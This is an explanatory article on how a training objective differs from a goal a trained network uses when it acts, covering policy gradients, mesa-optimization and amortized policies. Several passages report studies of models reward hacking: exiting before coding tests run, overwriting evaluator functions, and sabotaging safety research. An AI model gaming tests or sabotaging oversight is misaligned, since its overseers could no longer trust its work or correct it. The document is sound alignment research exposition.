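# Training-time and run-time roles of an objective in a neural network

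## Two roles an objective can play

In machine learning, an objective is a quantity that the builders of a system want to make as large or as small as possible, such as the points scored in a game or the share of photographs labeled wrongly. An objective can play two roles in a neural network. During training, it can determine how the network's internal numbers change. When the network is in use, it may also contain or receive something that represents an objective, and use that to choose its outputs. Everyday talk about AI mixes up the two roles, because a phrase like "it maximizes its score" can describe either. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, distinguish them because a network trained on one objective may act on a different one, or on none.

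In the Atari game Kangaroo, for example, the player moves a mother kangaroo up ladders towards her joey while monkeys come to punch her and throw coconuts. Collecting fruit, punching monkeys and reaching the joey all earn points. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) trained networks to play from the screen image over 200 million frames. They used PPO, a common procedure that adjusts a network to increase its score. The trained networks typically scored about 13,500, while people who had practiced for ten to fifteen minutes averaged about 460.

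It is easy to say both that researchers trained this network to maximize its score and that it is trying to maximize its score. The first claim is about the network's past, so nothing the network does later can make it false. The second is about how the network picks its moves now, so we can use it to predict how the network will play. For example, if the network is trying to maximize its score, its play should not collapse when the game gets easier.

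Blüml and colleagues made the game easier by overwriting its memory to remove the monkeys and the coconuts, so that the kangaroo could collect fruit and walk to her joey safely. The human players, who earned a bonus for good scores, improved from about 460 points to about 2,430, though they had also had another 15 minutes of practice by then. The network's score fell to 0. Five other networks, which had learned the game by other methods, scored between 0 and 81.

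A score of zero is evidence against the claim that the network was trying for points, but it doesn't refute it. A screen without monkeys is unlike anything in the network's training, and a network that did keep track of points could fail there because it misread the screen. Blüml and colleagues attribute the collapse to shortcuts, and observe that in Kangaroo the networks prioritized hitting enemies over rescuing the joey. Their results for Pong show how such a shortcut can work. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so a network can infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. When the researchers held the opponent still while the ball came towards the network's side, the network went from winning by 18 points to losing by 15. Whatever caused the collapse, it is still true that the researchers trained these networks to maximize score.

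### Weights, rewards and graders

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine which output each input produces. This mapping from what a system observes to what it does is its policy. For the Kangaroo network, the observation is the last four frames of the game and the output is a joystick move.

Training usually starts from random weights. A program runs the network, computes a number that measures how good the outputs were, and changes the weights slightly so that the number would have been better. The number is called a loss if lower is better, and usually a reward if higher is better. The standard way to change the weights is gradient descent. The program uses calculus to find, for all the weights at once, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. With a reward, it moves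 the weights in the direction that increases the reward. The program repeats this process, often millions of times.

In supervised learning, the program has the right answer for each example. It shows the network a photograph of a cat, compares the output with the label "cat", and computes the loss from the difference. In reinforcement learning, the program scores what the network did, without a right answer to compare it with. Training then seeks a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, commonly the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A common choice is a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) contrasts this with a supervised objective on tasks that take many steps. The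 supervised objective covers the network's output at every step, while the outcome reward comes only at the end and doesn't show which step went wrong.

A language model is a network that receives text and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. Developers first train it to predict text that people have written, then typically continue with reinforcement learning on its own answers. This second stage needs a grader, a process that scores a model's outputs in training or in a test. The grader may be a program that checks a sum, a person, or another network. *Controllable AI* (2026) explains that what people want from a language model is hard to observe directly, so training uses a learned stand-in, most often a reward model, a network fitted to records of people's preferences. Training therefore adjusts the weights toward what the grader rewards, which can differ from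 what the developers intended.

After training stops, the weights stay fixed, and the network is called a frozen network. It still turns inputs into outputs, but rewards and losses no longer change it. If someone deleted the code that passed rewards to the training procedure and let the Kangaroo network play another thousand games, it would make the same moves in the same situations.

Training and acting need not be separate. *Two Notions of a Goal* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that people learn and act at the same time, revising their goals as they pursue them. In a model with a training cut-off, the two processes happen separately, so frozen networks are useful for studying what each contributes.

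### Training objective and run-time objective

A training objective is the loss or reward whose value determines how the weights change during training, so it is a cause of the weights. Changing the objective while keeping the network's design and the training situations the same should produce different weights, and usually a different policy.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on transformers, the type of network used in today's language models. The researchers trained the networks from rewards alone and compared their behavior with several known decision rules. When the reward depended on the final outcome, the networks behaved most like a rule that plans over all the remaining steps. When each step earned its own immediate reward, they behaved most like a rule that considers only the next step. Changing the reward changed the policy, which shows that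 the reward had a causal effect, but a close match in behavior does not establish whether a network plans internally.

A run-time objective is a goal that the trained network represents or receives, and uses to choose among outputs when it acts. The network consults the objective if its choice depends, at that moment, on a state that represents what is to be achieved. If that state changes to represent a different goal while the weights stay fixed, the choice changes too.

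A frozen network with weights θ takes an observation s and computes an output a = π_θ(s). A training objective J affects a by shaping θ during training, and J need not appear in the calculation of a from s. A run-time objective g does appear in that calculation, as in a = π_θ(s, g), where g is either another input or an internal state that the network computes from s.

The words "stands for what is to be achieved" exclude many of the inputs a network may receive. Many games print the score on the screen, so a frozen network that receives the screen as input also receives the score. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, studied a network that played Amidar, an Atari game resembling Pac-Man. A standard method for finding which parts of a picture affect a network's output often gave the printed score as much importance as the player's character. The researchers then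 changed only the printed score. When they reset it to zero every few steps or replaced it with random numbers, the network played worse, typically because its character died early.

So the printed score did influence the choice of moves. But Amidar unfolds the same way each time, and one explanation Atrey and colleagues considered is that the network had learned a lookup table from score to move. A score used that way works like a clock, indicating how far the game has progressed. It does not represent a goal, even though training maximized it. Finding the objective among a network's inputs is therefore not enough to show that the network uses it as a goal.

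Since an objective may or may not have shaped the weights, and the network may or may not consult it, there are four combinations.

| System | Objective | Shaped the weights? | Consulted when acting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess program that trains on wins and losses, then searches for the move with the best winning chances | Winning | Yes | Yes |
| An image classifier | Few wrong labels | Yes | No |
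| A language model whose user asks for the cheapest train to Vienna | A cheap ticket | No | Yes |
| Any network running on a computer | Warming the room | No | No |

In the train ticket example, training gave the model its general ability to follow requests, and the particular objective came in only with the user's message. The warm room example shows that a network can bring about an outcome every time without that outcome playing either role.

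Whether an objective is used in training, at run time, or both affects how easily it can be changed. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026), a study of software that defends computer networks, compares adjusting the reward during training with steering the trained system during use. The main drawback of adjusting the reward is that the system must be retrained whenever priorities change. An objective supplied at run time can change from one decision to the next.

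### Base objectives and mesa-objectives

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gives the best-known version of this distinction in alignment research. The paper calls what a system is "optimized to do" its purpose, and what it "optimizes for" its goal. A bottle cap has a purpose, because a designer searched among possible shapes for one that keeps water in, but it has no goal in this sense, because nothing in the cap searches for anything.

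Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system meets this definition depends on the algorithm it runs, and can't be determined from its behavior alone. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible weights. If a trained network also qualifies, they call it a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they give as the opposite of *meta*, and they call the objective it uses in its search the mesa-objective. The base objective is the criterion by which training selected the network. The behavioral objective is the one an observer would infer from what the system does. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, though a trivial one.

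In their example of how the two can diverge, a network learns to solve mazes in which every door happens to be red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. On the training mazes, an objective that gives 1 for reaching anything red would produce the same rewards. The rewards differ only in a maze with blue doors and red objects elsewhere. In *Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay by one of the co-authors, Mikulik (2019) says a frozen network in such a maze might go to the blue door, break down and walk into walls, or go competently to the red object. The Kangaroo networks, with the monkeys gone, look more like the one that breaks down. The network that goes to the red object is the worrying case, because it is still skilled but uses that skill for something nobody wanted.

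Mikulik also argues briefly that the policy cannot be pursuing the reward. The policy makes each decision independently of the reward signal, which only adjusts the policy between actions, and "one cannot be pursuing something one has no direct access to". The premise that decisions are independent of the signal holds for the standard training setup. The conclusion is sound for the signal itself, but it does not rule out a state inside the network that represents reward, and Mikulik allows for one. People pursue many things they can access only through a representation, such as next year's harvest.

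The base objective is the same as a training objective. A mesa-objective is narrower than a run-time objective because it requires search. For example, a robot might receive the request "bring the red cup" and produce learned movements without comparing alternatives. If the request changes to the blue cup, the movements change to match. The robot consults an objective, but it is not an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

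A harder case is a policy that neither searches nor uses a representation of a goal. Suppose that no state in the Kangaroo network represents points, the joey, or any other result to bring about. The network would then be an amortized policy, which returns a learned response to each screen because the optimizing was done during training. It would have a base objective and some behavioral objective. Hubinger and colleagues would say it has no goal in their sense, but they acknowledge in a footnote that they are assuming search gives a system enough structure to have coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. Mikulik is looser still, treating "optimiser" as a metaphor for goal-directedness and allowing that a better account might replace the metaphor.

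This leaves an empirical question and a philosophical one. The empirical question is how an experimenter can find out whether a frozen network, when it acts, also uses an objective that shaped it. The philosophical question is about operative goals, which are goals that help explain what a system does. If training on an objective produced a network's dispositions, but nothing in the network represents that objective when it acts, can the objective still be an operative goal of the network?

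## How reward shapes the weights and then drops out

Both questions depend on what a reward does to a network, and for the most common training methods it is possible to work that out by hand. PPO, the procedure behind the Kangaroo network, is an elaborate version of a simple rule called the policy gradient. One update under that rule goes as follows. The network takes an input s and gives each possible action a probability. The program draws one action, a, at random according to those probabilities, and carries it out. The game or the grader returns a reward, R. The program then changes the weights θ by

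Δθ = α(R − b)∇log π_θ(a|s)

Here π_θ(a|s) is the probability that the network gave to the action it took, and ∇ is the direction of weight change that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The step size α sets how far the weights move. The baseline b is often an average of recent rewards. Subtracting it from the reward makes the action more likely after a better-than-usual result and less likely after a worse one.

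The reward enters this formula once, as part of a number. The program gets the direction by working backwards through the network's calculation of the probability and finding how much each weight affected it. If the Kangaroo network has just punched a monkey, a weight that had no effect on the probability of punching doesn't change, however many points the punch scored. The update also doesn't depend on why the game awarded the points, so for the same screen and move, 200 points for a punch and 200 points from a bug in the scoring code would change the weights in the same way.

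### A worked example

Take a policy with two actions, A and B, and no input. Its only weights are two numbers, z_A and z_B, called logits. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

π(A) = e^(z_A) / (e^(z_A) + e^(z_B))

Both logits start at 0, so each action has probability 0.50. Action A has a reward of 1, action B has a reward of 0, α is 1 and b is 0.

For the softmax, the gradient of log π(A) is 1 − π(A) with respect to z_A and −π(B) with respect to z_B. If the first draw is A, the reward of 1 multiplies the gradient (0.5, −0.5), the logits become 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of A rises from 0.50 to about 0.73. If the second draw is also A, the gradient is only about (0.27, −0.27) because A is already more likely than B. The logits move to about 0.77 and −0.77, and the probability of A rises to about 0.82.

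Drawing B would have changed nothing, because the direction is multiplied by B's reward of 0. With a baseline of 0.5, drawing B first would have counted as worse than usual, moving the logits to 0.25 and −0.25 and the probability of A to about 0.62.

Single updates are random, but on average they move the weights toward higher expected reward. At the start, the policy picks A half the time, and each pick moves z_A by 0.5, so the average change in z_A is 0.25. The expected reward in this example is π(A), and its slope with respect to z_A at the start is also 0.25. In general, the update averaged over the actions the policy might take points in the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. Subtracting a baseline does not change this average, because the directions for all the actions, weighted by their probabilities, sum to zero.

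With a language model, the action is usually a whole answer. Its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its pieces, and one reward multiplies the direction for all of them. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used a common variant that draws several answers to the same question and takes their average reward as the baseline. Their model learned to cheat on coding tests. Once every answer in a group cheated successfully, each reward equaled the average, so R − b was close to zero. The model still received full reward, but its weights practically stopped changing.

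### After the weights freeze

Suppose we now freeze the weights of the two-action policy when A has probability 0.82, then change the rules so that B gives a reward of 1 and A gives 0. The policy still picks A 82% of the time, because the formula for π(A) includes the two logits but not the reward. Its average reward per choice falls from 0.82 to 0.18 and stays there.

The causal order is reward, then weights, then action. If R now stands for the whole reward function,

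P(a | s, θ, R) = P(a | s, θ)

Given the weights and the input, the action is independent of the reward function. Someone who knows both can't predict the action any better by learning what training rewarded. The reward function affects the action only through the weights, and whether it can still explain the action is a separate question.

Rewards can still affect a system in use, most simply through continued learning. If the updates in the example continued after the rules changed, the system would take five or six choices on average to pick B. One reward for B would then cut the probability of A from 0.82 to about 0.47. Even then, earlier rewards would affect each choice only through the weights at that moment.

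Past results can also reach a model through its input. In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), researchers had several OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, reflect on a task repeatedly within one context. Without further training, the models began specification gaming, which means scoring well by a route the designers did not intend. The equation above still holds, because the record of earlier attempts is part of s. But an experimenter who changes the reward and sees a frozen model's behavior change should check what was in the model's input.

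A third possibility is a search that developers add around the network. A program might draw several answers from the frozen policy, score each one, and return the best. Suppose the program uses the two-action policy and a scorer that favors B. With two draws, it returns A only if both are A, which has a probability of 0.68. With ten draws, the probability of returning A falls to about 0.14. The network is unchanged, but the combined system now uses a score when it acts, so changing the score changes what the system does.

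### Different rewards, identical networks

The update uses only rewards that the program received. Suppose two reward functions agree on every state and action that comes up in training, and differ everywhere else. Two training runs, one with each function, start with the same weights and the same sequence of random numbers. Both draw the same first action, receive the same reward and make the same update, so their weights are still equal. The same argument applies to every later step, so the two runs end with identical weights.

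In Hubinger and colleagues' mazes, for example, every door in training is red, so a reward function that gives 1 for any door would produce the same network as one that gives 1 for a red door and −1,000 for a blue one. If that network later reaches a blue door, it scores 1 under the first function and −1,000 under the second.

Nobody can infer a network's goal, if it has one, from its reward function. For example, rewarding correct answers and rewarding whatever the grader marks as correct produce the same rewards as long as the grader makes no mistakes. What the network does in a new situation depends on the rewards it actually received, its starting weights, its design and the examples it saw. This matters less in a small game where training covers every situation, but it matters a great deal for a language model, because training covers only a small fraction of what users might type.

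### Similar rewards, different dispositions

Networks can also behave differently when their training signals are nearly the same. The clearest demonstrations come from inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the behavior they don't want, then remove the instruction when the model is in use. Two groups developed the idea independently in 2025 and published papers with the same main title. Both used supervised training on given answers, where the update has the same form as the policy gradient, with a fixed positive number in place of the reward.

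Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on short math problems whose answers they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model picked up both habits and carried them over to unrelated questions. They then trained it on the same answers with an added instruction, "You always speak in Spanish." When given new questions without the instruction, this model answered in English, still often in capitals. When the training instruction asked for capitals instead, the model later wrote in Spanish with almost no capitalization. In a second experiment, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Training without the instruction produced about 60% Spanish and 40% French, but when the instruction accompanied only the Spanish half, the trained model never used Spanish.

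The two-action example suggests part of the reason. Its second update was smaller than its first because A was already likely. Similarly, an instruction to speak Spanish makes a Spanish answer likely before training starts, so the update has less to change. Tan and colleagues propose roughly this explanation, and they tested it by first teaching a small model that an assistant named Bob speaks Spanish and one named Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as the direct instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

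Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used less artificial data. They trained Qwen 2 7B, a small open model, on programs that all passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of the four training instructions that asked for this cheating, the model still solved more problems properly than it had before training. Instructions about unrelated matters, such as writing in lowercase, did much worse, so a mismatch between training and test prompts can't by itself explain the result. They also measured how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted behavior before training. In four of the five cases they examined, this correlated with how well the instruction later protected against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the untrained Qwen model didn't follow the instructions at all, and the comparison failed.

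The evidence is thinner for reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learn to cheat on coding tasks can also become worse in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging safety research. When a system prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated, but this no longer led to other bad behavior. Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. An honest solution fails these tests, while a program that exits before they run gets the reward. Every prompt described the available cheats, and the inoculating prompts added that passing the grading script was the only goal. The rule for assigning reward was the same throughout.

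They then scored the models on ten measures of misconduct, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system and whether it would frame a colleague. Jose and Stastny found that models that had learned to cheat without inoculation scored worse than models that had never learned to cheat, while the inoculated models scored about the same as the latter. However, there was little harm to prevent, since learning to cheat raised the average misconduct score only from 0.265 to 0.298 when the blackmail test was excluded.

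In a variation in the same study, Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 19,000 invented documents describing a link between cheating on rewards and consequentialist ethics, the view that only outcomes matter. After learning to cheat through reinforcement learning, this model gave markedly more consequentialist answers to moral questions. The original model did not do so after the same reinforcement learning. The reward was unrelated to ethics in both cases. Training on such documents could also backfire. A model trained on another set, which presented cheating as helpful to developers, spoke well of cheating when asked but showed more misconduct after reinforcement learning than a model without such preparation.

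In a 2026 replication at the UK AI Security Institute, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models from two families. The models cheated consistently, but their misconduct elsewhere was patchy. A reader pointed out that the prompt asking the model to cheat had produced the highest average misconduct. The reply in the discussion of the researchers' post was that low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much about inoculation. This replication therefore leaves the effect of inoculation under reinforcement learning undecided, though another open replication supports it.

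Inoculation changes which answers a model tries during reinforcement learning, so the rewards it receives are similar but not identical. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) separate sampling from updating. Their method samples an answer under a prompt s₁ that discourages misbehavior, then updates the model as if the answer had followed a prompt s₂ that permits it. In the notation above, the program samples a from π_θ(·|s₁) but moves the weights along ∇log π_θ(a|s₂). The scoring rule does not change, only the direction of the update. Models trained this way learned less sycophancy and were less likely to overwrite the functions that evaluated them.

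An update made under one prompt mostly changes behavior under that prompt, and the unwanted behavior may remain there. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on a data set that included 90 harmless answers matching Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. When prompted in the format of those examples, a model trained without inoculation said its name was Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculated models, which were trained with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, almost never said this without a system prompt. They said it nearly 100% of the time when the training instruction was restored, and some also said it when the prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters.

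In a different experiment, Dubiński and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers, as in reinforcement learning, with GPT-4.1 trained on another model's answers. Under the exact inoculation prompt, the first gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time and the second about 22%. Under similar prompts, the model trained on its own answers gave no misaligned answers. Inoculation therefore moves a behavior to other inputs at least as much as it removes it. Similar training signals still produced different networks, but the difference shows up only if the tests include the right prompts.

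### Is reward what the trained network is after?

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner concluded from the way rewards act on weights that reward is not the trained agent's optimization target. Turner's essay makes a claim about what reward is and a prediction about what goals trained networks will have, and the two need different support.

Turner argued that a reward function is better thought of as a schedule of reinforcement than as a statement of how good each outcome would be, which is how people often read it, because in training a reward only adjusts the network. This fairly describes the policy gradient formula. One of Hubinger's co-authors replied that their 2019 paper had relied on the same understanding, and that whether to call reward an objective is a question of terminology. That seems right. The average update moves the network toward higher expected reward, so reward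 is a target of the training algorithm, but we can't yet conclude anything about the policy that the algorithm produces.

Turner predicted that trained agents would not come to care mainly about reward. The essay defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. This definition is based on the agent's choices, so a network could satisfy it without representing reward at all.

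Much of the argument depends on which computations the update strengthens. If a robot gets a reward whenever it puts trash in a bin, the update strengthens the computations about trash and bins that it was running at the time. If the robot later works out that a button delivers the reward, it has no obvious motive to press it, because it has no history of acting for the sake of reward. It may even have a motive not to, since pressing the button would train it out of caring about trash. Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it, but softened this claim within months because an update can also create new computations.

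The most direct reply was that training selects for high reward. When the rewarded action differs from the task, a policy of doing whatever will be rewarded should outscore a policy of doing the task, so gradient descent should favor it. Turner answered that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always accompanies reward, such as finished tasks or, in the red-door mazes, red things. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet most people want many things more than they want as many descendants as possible. A critic found the comparison with evolution weak because so much else in a human brain shapes what people pursue.

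The dispute depends largely on how often doing the task and earning the reward require different actions during training. If they never do, a policy that pursues the task and one that pursues the reward receive identical updates, so training can't favor either. Critics pointed out that this requires a reward function that matches the task perfectly, and real graders make mistakes. In Jose and Stastny's coding problems, the task and the reward always required different actions, and the model learned to do what earned the reward. But it may have learned only a narrower habit, such as exiting the program early whenever tests appear, so showing that a model acts on a belief about its grader requires a different kind of experiment.

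Some learning algorithms provably reach the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume that the learner explores by repeatedly trying every action in every situation. Turner compared this to a theorem that everyone must end up addicted to the most rewarding drug on earth. That theorem would not apply to people who never try the drug, and the proofs would likewise not apply to a network that never tampers with its reward during training.

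Turner had asked why a network early in training would have any thoughts about reward for an update to strengthen. In 2025 Turner narrowed the argument, acknowledging that a language model may well have such thoughts from the start because it has learned from a great deal of text about rewards and training. Whether reinforcement learning then builds on those thoughts is an empirical question, which Turner took up again in an essay on reward hacking.

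Turner made the other concession in 2023, when he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradients, methods that adjust a policy directly without having it plan over predicted consequences. A model-based agent may instead learn to predict how much reward each course of action would bring and choose the one with the highest prediction, in which case it consults a representation of reward whenever it acts. One critic thought the restriction excluded most of what mattered, since people plan this way when a decision is important and very capable AI systems probably will too. But planning with a learned model doesn't guarantee that an agent cares about reward itself. Many people, for example, say they would refuse a machine that gave them a lifetime of simulated pleasure. Turner guessed that the key factor is how much of a system's computation when it acts is search.

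## Policies that search and policies that only look up

A policy that searches finds an answer for the current situation by comparing possible actions against an objective. This is called direct optimization. In amortized optimization, the system leaves that comparison to training and returns what it has learned.

Let J(a; s) measure how good action a is in situation s. A direct optimizer takes the situation it is in and computes

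a*(s) = arg max_a J(a; s)

which is the action with the highest J. An amortized optimizer uses a network f, with weights φ, that turns a situation straight into an action. Training looks for the weights that do best on average over the training situations:

φ* = arg max_φ E_s[J(f_φ(s); s)]

When the system acts, it returns f_φ*(s) without evaluating J.

Amortizing computation means spreading it over many uses. Training a model takes a lot of computation, but each later answer takes little. In one example from *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022), solving a batch of 1,024 optimization problems from scratch took 8 seconds, while a trained model produced answers of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds.

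The second formula trains the network on J itself. *Meta Optimal Transport* (2022) points out that this doesn't require knowing the correct solutions beforehand. Developers can instead compute solutions with a slow solver and train the network to reproduce them, which is common in chess. The training objective then measures how close the network's outputs are to the solver's answers, and J affects the weights only through those answers.

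Amos calls a model fully amortized if it produces its answer without access to the objective, and semi-amortized if it uses the objective while producing the answer, usually over several rounds. By this definition, most policies trained by reinforcement learning are fully amortized. But the definition depends only on whether the designers gave the network access to the objective. A network without that access may have learned its own approximation of the objective and may use it when it acts, so a fully amortized policy may still have a run-time objective.

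### The amortization gap

One mapping has to serve every situation, so in some of them it usually does worse than a fresh calculation would. The average loss is the amortization gap:

gap = E_s[J(a*(s); s) − J(f_φ(s); s)]

The gap is never negative, and it is zero only if the network returns a best action in almost every situation. A gap can arise because the network is too limited to represent the ideal mapping, or because training did not produce it.

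In *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020) estimated how far a policy's outputs fell short of optimal for simulated robots that had learned to walk and run. They took the policy's output in 100 random states and improved it with gradient ascent on the estimated objective. The improvements were small and barely affected how well the trained robots moved. A more accurate optimizer helped mainly during training, because it led the robots to explore more promising movements. Marino and colleagues also explain that a direct mapping needs retraining for a new objective because it gets no feedback from the objective until after it has produced an output.

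### Food to the left, water to the right

In a simple example, an agent starts in cell 3 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. Cell 1 contains food worth 1 and cell 5 contains water worth 0.5. The episode ends when the agent reaches either, and each step multiplies the value of what it reaches by 0.9.

In cell 3, a planner computes the value of each route. The food and the water are both two steps away, so going left to the food is worth 1 × 0.9² = 0.81 and going right to the water is worth 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.405. The planner goes left. A second agent looks up cell 3 in a table filled in during training, finds "left", and also goes left. An observer could not tell the two agents apart, but only the planner computes the values of the routes and would recompute them if the food lost its value.

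Here both agents earn 0.81, so there is no amortization gap. Suppose instead that the food and water swap places in one episode out of ten, and that both agents can see where the food is. The planner still earns 0.81 every time. If the table has only one entry per cell, its best policy is still "left". That earns 0.81 in nine episodes and 0.405 in the tenth, an average of about 0.77, so the gap is about 0.04. A larger table, with an entry for each combination of cell and layout, would close the gap without storing any values.

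### What different policies consult

Most real systems fall between the planner and the table. The list below orders them by what they use to choose an action and shows how each would handle the corridor.

| Policy | What it consults | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | A model of the moves, and a reward or value function | Works out 0.81 and 0.405, and takes the larger |
| Network that outputs action values | A learned value for each action | Returns 0.81 and 0.405 from memory, and takes the larger |
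| Policy with a goal or target return as input | The goal or target it receives | Goes left for "food" and right for "water" |
| Iterative refinement or written reasoning | Feedback on a draft, or its own text so far | Drafts "right", checks it, and changes to "left" |
| Single pass with no goal variable | The situation only | Goes left |

Tree search is the clearest case of consulting an objective. Chess programs have combined search with an evaluation function since the early papers of Turing and Shannon, as *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts. Modern engines also use amortized parts. The network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, has a policy output that suggests moves and a value output that estimates who will win. The engine searches possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the policy output favors or that have led to good estimates, and plays the move it has examined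 most.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured how much the search adds in Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means that the stronger player should score about ten points out of eleven. In a tournament between programs, Leela reached 2858 with 400 simulated continuations per move, but only 2292 when it played the top suggestion of its policy output. It did better, at 2418, when it looked one move ahead, using only its value output to estimate the position after each legal move and choosing the best. AlphaZero, an earlier engine from DeepMind, showed the same order, with 2470 for search, 1777 for the policy output and 1992 for the value output.

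A network that outputs action values doesn't need a model of what its moves lead to. In the corridor, it would store the numbers 0.81 and 0.405 and compare them. These numbers represent how much reward each action will bring, and the choice depends on them, since overwriting 0.81 with 0.1 would send the agent to the right. But the network doesn't need to record that the 0.81 came from food. It uses the result of an earlier evaluation and cannot redo it.

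A policy can take its goal as an input and respond in a single pass, like the robot asked for the red cup. Some policies receive a target return, which is the total reward they should reach. If such a policy were asked for 0.405 in the corridor, it would go right, even though it could get more by going left.

Chess networks that imitate players of a given strength are a borderline case. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) found that one such network used deeper parts of itself at higher skill settings. A run-time input can therefore change the computation substantially while the weights stay fixed. It is less clear whether a skill level is a goal, because the network may only reproduce what players at that level tend to do.

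In iterative refinement, the network proposes an action, receives information about how to improve it, and proposes again. Marino and colleagues built a policy of this kind. With λ standing for the numbers that describe the current proposal, each round computes

λ ← f_φ(s, λ, ∇_λJ)

where ∇_λJ is the direction in which changing the proposal would raise the estimated objective fastest. After five rounds per step, this policy performed as well as or better than a direct mapping on all eight simulated robot tasks. It also worked at once with a new way of estimating value, without retraining. However, a policy that pursues an estimate more effectively also exploits its errors more. The value estimates became too optimistic, and the researchers had to penalize uncertain ones more heavily.

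Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer are the hardest to place in the table. A model may restate the request, list some options and compare them, with each later word depending on the earlier ones. If changing the stated goal in that text changes the answer, the model is using the text as an objective. But the model may also write a comparison that has no effect on its answer. The same model can therefore belong in different places in the table for different answers.

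The last row is also hard to apply because designers who gave a network no goal as input and no search procedure still can't be sure what training has produced inside it.

### Looking ahead without programmed search

By early 2024, a network could play strong chess without search. Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million games from Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading engine that searches, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the resulting 15 billion or so estimates. To play, a program gives the transformer the position and each legal move in turn, then picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

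In fast games against people on Lichess, the transformer reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Nearly every new game soon leads to positions that are not in the training data, so memorized positions can't explain this rating. The transformer still did worse than its teacher, the version of Stockfish that had produced the training data. In the tournament between programs, the transformer was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2711. With that difference in rating, the weaker player should get less than one point in ten games. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that larger networks alone might not close the gap.

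A few months later, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked inside Leela's network, again without its search. They selected about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White gives up a knight, a pawn has to capture it, and a rook then moves to a particular square and checkmates. The rook move is the third move, counting each side's turns separately, but the network only had to output the first.

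Leela's network keeps separate internal activity for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could change the activity at one square at a time. They made a small change to the position that altered which move was best, recorded the resulting activity, and copied it into a run on the original puzzle. Copying the activity at the third move's square weakened the network's preference for the correct first move, on average by the equivalent of a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's square and the square changed in the position, the most influential other square had less than a third of that effect on average.

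The researchers also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting a single number in it to zero did substantial damage in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier, or probe, could predict the third move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

This is strong evidence that training had produced some form of look-ahead, at least in difficult tactical positions. A policy without programmed search is therefore not necessarily fully amortized. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle. They did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would have called search.

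*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found traces of moves up to the seventh, although the probe decoded the seventh quite poorly. In 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play, disturbing the squares involved in one line often made the network switch to the other, as expected if it evaluates both. The effects depended heavily on the type of position, and the component that was important in some puzzles hardly mattered in others.

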